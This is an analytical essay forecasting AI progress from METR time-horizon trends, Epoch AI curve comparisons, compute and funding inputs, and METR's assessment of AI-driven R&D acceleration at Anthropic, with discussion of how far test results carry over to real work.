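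The November 2026 estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months is almost the same as the one from METR's original tasks for models since 2024, and slower than the 2.9 months from the enlarged suite. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the fast pace that began in 2024 seems more likely to have continued than to have quickened again. The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slightly slower than the estimate. A fitted line need not pass through the first and last points, so the two figures don't conflict, but the decimal place in 3.6 deserves little weight.

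### From 27 hours to a month and a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167. Starting from 27 hours, a month-long task is log₂(167/27) = 2.6 doublings away, and a year-long task is log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2 doublings away. Multiplying these numbers by the doubling time gives the wait from the starting date to each forecast date.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
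|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 8 months (July 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 9–10 months (September 2027) | 22 months (autumn 2028) |
| 4.3 months | 11 months (October 2027) | 27 months (early 2029) |
| 7 months | 18 months (mid-2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

In the bottom row, progress slows to its pace before 2024, when the horizon doubled every seven months. AI would still have even odds of completing a month-long software task by the middle of 2028. In March 2025, the same doubling time applied to a one-hour horizon gave a date in the middle of 2029. That date is about a year later because it doesn't include the faster growth since then, which a slowdown now wouldn't undo.

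These dates are for a 50% success rate. An 80% success rate would come later, and the trend line gives a rough estimate of the delay. In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. Closing that gap would take 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the current pace. Claude Opus 4.5's gap is nearly elevenfold, which would take more than a year to close. This calculation assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but in early 2026 some readers of *METR Time Horizons* said that the 80% horizon had grown rapidly up to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and had since returned to roughly its earlier growth rate. If they were right, reliable work on long tasks would fall further and further behind the dates for 50% success.

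### Why the slope is steadier than the points

Many errors in the time horizon affect every model alike, so they distort the trend less than they distort the individual measurements. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be one doubling too high on the logarithmic chart. Correcting this would lower every point by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. The true horizon in November 2026 would be 13.5 hours, and AI would reach month-long tasks one doubling later than in the table. Those tasks would be about 13 months away at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 25 months away at a doubling time of seven.

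If the measured horizons are all *c* times too long, the forecast date should be later by *d* × log₂ *c*, where *d* is the doubling time. Even a tenfold error delays the date by only 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the current pace. So people who disagree about how impressive today's AI is can still give similar dates.

ErnestScribbler varied the human completion times in METR's data to test how errors in them affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR found a similar pattern outside software, with exponential growth in several domains whose horizons were at very different levels.

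Single readings are much more uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had calculated a month earlier that the old trend would bring the record to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, so 12 hours in February was startling. But the interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecast starting from this reading alone would be uncertain by 13 months, even before including uncertainty about the slope. Cotra, who works at METR, said she didn't take the specific number literally.

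The argument fails when an error grows with the length of the task. If METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its 27-hour tasks take 13.5, the leading horizon grew from 1 hour to 13.5 in those 20 months, which is 3.75 doublings instead of 4.75. Each doubling would then have taken 5.3 months instead of 4.2. Month-long tasks would be 19 months away, compared with 11 if both task lengths were right and 15 if both were double the true length.

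Something like this happened when METR changed its tasks in early 2026. GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, which made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. ErnestScribbler mentions another possible error of this kind, which nobody outside METR can test without more data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish sooner than a typical professional. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's line shows.

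An error in the slope also matters more the further the line goes. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, on the enlarged suite, was 107 to 161 days. For month-long tasks, 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, the ends of this interval give dates 5 months apart. For year-long tasks they are 11 months apart. The predicted horizons spread even faster:

| Time after November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
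|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 1 year | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 3 years | 27,600 hours (14 working years) | 950 hours (6 working months) |

After six months the two lines differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the error of a single measurement. After three years, one line projects that AI will complete single tasks containing more work than some people do in a third of a career, while the other projects that it will complete half-year projects. Forecasters can therefore treat the slope as well known for the next few doublings, but it is much less reliable after that.

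The slope also depends on the skill. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. The horizon for models such as GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and it had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The horizon of agents that can write, run and correct code doubled about every seven months over most of that period, and has lately doubled every 3.6 months. A critic of these forecasts argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI have also grown much more slowly than the extended METR line. An error in the level would shift the forecast date by a few months, but if the work that matters has a different slope, adjusting the starting point will not correct the forecast.

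### Lines that bend

Forecasters who extend a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic axis assume that the growth rate stays the same. They have several alternatives, each with a different shape on that axis.

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, so that the line bends upwards. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less. Month-long tasks would arrive after about 9 months, hardly sooner than on the straight line, but year-long tasks would arrive after 17 months instead of 22. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on), so the formula gives an infinite horizon in November 2029. A hyperbola also reaches infinity at a finite date. No one expects a machine that can do infinitely long tasks, so such a curve must fail at some point, but it may describe the years before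 that quite well. An infinite horizon could also represent an AI that could do any task a person could do, however long, because no finite horizon would describe it.

An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. A two-piece fit uses one straight line before a break and another after it, and the second line may start higher than the first ended.

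A jump in the trend brings every future date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones. *METR Time Horizons* considers an intermediate case, in which the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 turns out to be temporary. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would be about ten times longer than under the old trend, or roughly two years ahead at the old pace. The post's best guess was that this slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, but METR's measurements up to November 2026 don't show it yet.

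In April 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, which compared eight curves on four measures. The curves included a single straight line, two-piece fits, a quadratic and a hyperbola. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics tests, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

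A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with later models. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curve after each, until the end of the record. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also repeated the comparison with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the conclusions held. This was a useful check because a record-setting model may owe its record partly to a lucky measurement.

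On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictor across these three was two straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's doubling times imply a similar speed-up, since going from seven months to 3.6 roughly doubles the pace.

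Epoch couldn't establish how fast the new pace was, because several upward-bending curves did almost as well as the pair of lines on each measure. The lines and curves agree about the recent past but diverge later, since the lines predict a steady pace from now on and the curves predict a rising one. A test of forecasts six months ahead can't do much to separate them. The pair of lines also has the advantage of hindsight, because Epoch decided in 2026 where to split the models, by which time everyone knew that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a second line.

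Only WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The record also contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch therefore has good evidence of a faster trend in those fields but little evidence about others.

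More recent ECI figures can be roughly compared with the time horizon. Epoch puts progress by the leading models at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* quotes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The agreement with METR's estimate of 3.6 months is encouraging, but these figures aren't independent of METR's because the rule of thumb comes from models on METR's chart.

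Anthropic's trend shows signs of a further bend. METR examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with its rivals.

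The case also shows that a jump is hard to tell from a change of slope when there are few data points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and, in his view, ruled out the single step. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public time-horizon record shows no comparable second bend, so a forecaster has reason to give the upward curves some weight but not to use one as the central case.

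### The predicted plateau

None of Epoch's eight curves levels off at a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported an S-curve, which does level off, at least as well as an exponential. METR had tried an S-curve itself and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

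Two teams fitted the same kind of curve to nearly the same data and got opposite answers, mainly because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, in minutes. Ge and colleagues' method gives almost no weight to early models. If a curve gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of the actual few seconds, it would be wrong by a factor of about a hundred or more but add only about 25 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes, or about 15%, would add 400. Their curve therefore mostly describes the models of a single year. It fits those models closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not design its line to minimize that error.

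An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the paper's curve must level off near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR had already published a higher estimate in December 2025, of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a model missing from the paper's list. The lower end of that estimate's interval was under two hours, so it didn't refute the curve on its own. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published within two weeks of the paper, did refute it, because even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours.

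Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, and it is the more interesting of the two. They treated an AI's horizon as a product of two abilities, that of the underlying language model and that of the reasoning added by later training:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both the base term and the reasoning term follow S-curves over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fit put the inflection point of the base curve at 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The fitted model's predictions were similar to METR's seven-month line up to about July 2026, then flattened while METR's line kept rising.

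The model is based on the idea that a series of S-curves can look like an exponential. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for the product of several S-curves with equally spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and stays close to a ceiling once the last component has passed its inflection. On a logarithmic axis, the slope of such a product can only fall. METR's slope rose after 2024, so the simplified version doesn't match the record by itself. The fitted model accounts for the rise by adding a new component when reasoning arrives.

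Measurements since then have gone against the predicted plateau. METR's seven-month line, starting from one hour in March 2025, reaches about five hours in July 2026. The reasoning term was then at about half its maximum, so it could at most double the horizon, and the base had little growth left. That puts the plateau very roughly at ten hours. By November 2026 the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours. That estimate comes from a new suite of tasks and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but only a larger error would make it consistent with the predicted plateau. Growth was also much faster than METR's line, which Ge and colleagues had thought too optimistic.

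Five months is a short time to test a predicted plateau. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledged that they had judged every curve on the data used to fit it and that their models had more adjustable numbers than METR's.

Their failure doesn't rule out a later S-curve. METR doesn't use one because its data shows no slowdown and because, before the inflection, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to ignore any particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't show that there is no ceiling. An S-curve with its inflection at a horizon of one year would be almost indistinguishable from an exponential today. It would barely change the date for month-long tasks but could delay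 multi-year tasks indefinitely.

Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives before the gains from reasoning run out. They leave that question to people who know how AI systems are built, because a curve fitted to release dates contains no information about it.

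## What drives the trend, and how AI now speeds up AI research

Whether another advance arrives in time depends on the inputs that produced earlier ones. Every year, AI developers train models with more computing power and find methods that use it more efficiently. They also have the models practise on tasks that a program can mark, and they raise the money to pay for this. If any of these inputs runs short, progress will slow. AI has recently become an input too, because it does a growing share of the research.

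### Computing power, methods, practice and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A larger training run needs more chips, more electricity or more time. Developers can't add much time, because a model that took three years to train would be obsolete by the time it was released.

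Electricity may run short first. If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the power supply has to grow almost threefold a year. A company that trains its best model at 300 megawatts today would then need 7 gigawatts in three years, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Anthropic reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators in September, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Chips could also limit growth, because one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes years to build.

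Funding for compute looks adequate for the next year. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, drawing on the company's filing to sell shares, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Observer gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter alone brought in more than the first half. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, just under the $70.7 billion the company has committed to spend, nearly all on computing, in the year to September 2027. It also had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But if yearly spending then tripled every year, it would reach $1.9 trillion in the year to September 2030, roughly the annual output of South Korea. Growth in compute will probably slow by about then, unless AI starts to earn money on the scale of a large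 national economy.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year, and Amodei guessed fourfold. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put it at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, counting better training data as well as better algorithms. At threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $37 million in three years, and at tenfold it would cost $1 million. No physical limit on these gains is in sight, but researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow these gains too.

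In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The spread of this method roughly coincided with a jump of about 90% in the growth rate of the best ECI score, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. Part of that gain took little extra compute because developers were using so little reinforcement learning at the start. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that part tenfold and use only 9% more compute in total. Once the share is 50%, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. This arithmetic was behind the prediction that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 would fade in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of human-written text because the model produces its own practice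 material, but it works best where a program can check the answers. If developers come to depend on it, progress could continue in programming and mathematics while slowing in work that is harder to score.

### When the feedback loop fades and when it runs away

Better AI can do more of the research that leads to better AI. Each improvement adds research effort, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. A simple equation combines the two effects:

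g = R^λ / A^β

Here *g* is the rate at which AI software improves, *R* is the research effort that goes into it, and *A* is the level the software has reached. All three are relative to today, so each starts at 1. The exponent *λ* sets how much the pace increases with extra effort. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, if effort stays the same, the pace halves each time the software becomes four times as good.

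Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort, so *R* equals *A* and the equation becomes

g = A^(λ − β)

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* takes six months, later doublings take the following numbers of months:

| | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
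|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.75 (loop fades) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12 | 29 |
| β = 0.5 (steady) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| β = 0.25 (runaway) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into 38 months. Something the equation leaves out, such as the physical limits of the chips, would stop the process before then, but *A* could rise a great deal first.

Stronger diminishing returns mean a larger β, and a shortage of compute means a smaller λ. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times the labour with the same chips doubles the output, which is the λ of 0.5 in the table. If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, λ falls to zero once the chips are fully in use, because ten times as many ideas help little when the company can test only as many as before. Any step that AI doesn't speed up has a similar effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%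 of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human review became the constraint when Claude wrote more code. Under Amdahl's law, which is the general rule, if writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

Companies also keep adding chips and staff, and with that outside growth, even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself gives a lasting speed-up. If *R* is *A* multiplied by some steadily growing outside input, and λ is smaller than β, progress settles at 1/(1 − λ/β) times the pace it would have had without feedback. That is twice the pace if λ is half of β, and ten times the pace if λ is nine-tenths of β. A company whose research has doubled in speed could have reached its new steady pace, or it could be in the early part of a runaway. To tell these apart, an observer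 needs to know whether the speed-up is still growing.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct outside evidence on the loop. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done alone. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics.

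In the main published measurement, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The record includes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

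METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025 but don't explain why it has lasted. METR's researchers estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the present acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The acceleration began at about the time Claude could first write code on its own for hours, which fits with AI being a cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps by assisting people, with some signs that research done by AI alone will soon matter more.

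METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no clear bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data. Its view changed several times as new information came in, so it isn't confident of this. In the equation's terms, the finding suggests that λ has not collapsed, but it doesn't show that λ is larger than β. Companies could also choose to slow down. Amodei called for this in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down alone and that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI.

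### How much weight the assessment can bear

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the key evidence it cut includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR's staff saw the full evidence and still disagreed among themselves, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can at least partly examine the measurement of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% as expert opinion.

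The measured speed-up depends on how the analyst fits the line. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, although 80,000 Hours says that nearly all were around two. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The reference period may have been slow. If the earlier pace was only 80% of normal, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would be 1.5 relative to the normal pace. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

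Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different argument. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a single jump in ability. Excluding that jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. This could be true even though growth in training compute has not sped up overall, because compute can grow at its usual average rate but reach the models in large steps. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR can reasonably rely on the unpublished evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Someone who gives that evidence little weight should stay closer to 1.4 than to 2. Even at 1.4, each year brings nearly five months of extra progress.

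AECI also covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that AECI includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's own index, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has recently solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The tests seem to have underestimated progress here, and METR lists this kind of underestimate among its own possible errors. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Such a rise would be evidence for a runaway rather than a new steady pace, but a few months of data can't settle which is happening.

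### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

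If labour and experiment compute matter equally, speeding up methods two to three times requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the effort needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for today is a tenfold speed-up in labour. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes, which is worth far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

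Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But such answers are poor evidence, so the agreement between 10 and 12 adds little support to Cotra's estimate. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI tools, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. METR thinks the tools probably save time now, but its follow-up could barely measure the effect. METR (2026) explained in a February update that lower pay had changed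 who took part, and that some developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to record.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) converts this into research output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, a standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much effective output per researcher. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helps only with coding. On Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times the labour would improve methods 1.7 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only about a third. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even if staff worked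 four times as fast, progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

So coding help of the kind Anthropic described by July would produce a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range. For the speed-up to reach a factor of two, AI must also be helping a lot with the rest of the work, such as choosing ideas and running experiments, or the newer internal models must be much more useful than the older ones. Both are plausible, but Anthropic removed the part of the assessment that contains most of the evidence for them.

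### Anthropic's threshold and its automation index

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the faster pace.

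In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Measurements of this kind can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was technically accurate but misleading. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a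 low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) finds the two statements compatible, since the earlier one covers only Mythos 5.2 and the later one covers the progress Anthropic expects from future models. Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, so a forecaster who counts it as separate confirmation of the AECI trend would probably be counting much of the same evidence twice.

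Anthropic also measures the share of its research that AI leads. By August 2026 its automation index had reached 26% of the measured work, up from almost nothing earlier in the year, though people still supervised. In a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extrapolated that Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on less than a year of data, and companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

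The index also can't account for the present speed-up by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR. By the same arithmetic, further automation matters much more as the share of automated work approaches 100%. Going from 26% to 50% would raise the speed-up from 1.35 times to 2 times, but going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 times to 20 times, if enough compute were available for the experiments.

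### Whether AI research is worth its price

All of this assumes that companies can afford to run the AI. Ord warns that the time-horizon trend could mislead if the cost of running AI agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete. Some of the apparent progress would then come from spending more on each task, and the best AI would become less competitive with people. Redwood Research replies that costs have risen because the tasks are longer. Leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what people would cost, and this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. For a 27-hour task, a person paid $100 an hour would cost $2,700, and the AI would cost about $81. An employer who needed two attempts to get one success would still save a great deal, provided that someone could easily spot the failure.

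Research differs from such tasks because it has no fixed finishing point, and a company can always spend more in search of a better result. For this kind of work, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon" in July 2026, which is the budget above which a person achieves more than an AI agent for the same money. METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural unit than time for comparing people and AI agents. In an invented example, $1,000 spent on an AI agent makes a program 3% faster, while $1,000 spent on an engineer makes it 1% faster. The agent then runs out of good ideas while the engineer keeps finding them. At $20,000 both have reached 5%, and above that the engineer does better, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $20,000. A proper comparison has to include the cost of compute for experiments as well as wages and the cost of running the AI.

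METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming. This counts against a large speed-up, because the contest is close to the algorithmic research that the feedback loop depends on. It also ought to suit AI, since a program can check the result. However, human competitors had already found many of the easier improvements, and the metric misses some things. The Decoder also notes that the newest models could change the results. Anthropic finished training two of the three unreleased models in METR's assessment after those results came out, so we can't tell from the July figures whether the company's best AI is now worth its price in open-ended research.

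## Whether progress on tests carries over to real work

The argument for powerful AI within a few years assumes that an AI which does better on tests will also do better at real work. That assumption has failed before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten human scores on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real use. The report attributes the gap to narrow tests and to test material that has leaked into training data, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*.

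A constant tenfold gap between performance on tests and in real work would delay the forecast by about a year at the current pace, as would a similar error in the measured task lengths. A gap that keeps widening is much more serious.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR chose tasks that a program could score, which excludes a lot of ordinary work and leaves little room for open-ended problems or judgement about what a client would want. Kwa and colleagues list this first among five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. The AI also works without coordinating or competing with others, and it seldom has to use a scarce resource sparingly. One mistake rarely ruins an attempt, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of timing people. Finally, the environment doesn't change unless the AI changes it, whereas a real programmer may find that a colleague has rewritten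 the same file.

METR's tasks also need little background knowledge. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project may be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. By that ratio, a horizon of 27 hours would be only 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's time. At the current pace, AI would need another 8 to 15 months to reach 27 hours of maintainer time.

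To measure the effect of these differences, Kwa and colleagues turned them into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. The average score was about 3 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score somewhere between 9 and 15. After allowing for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But AI improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

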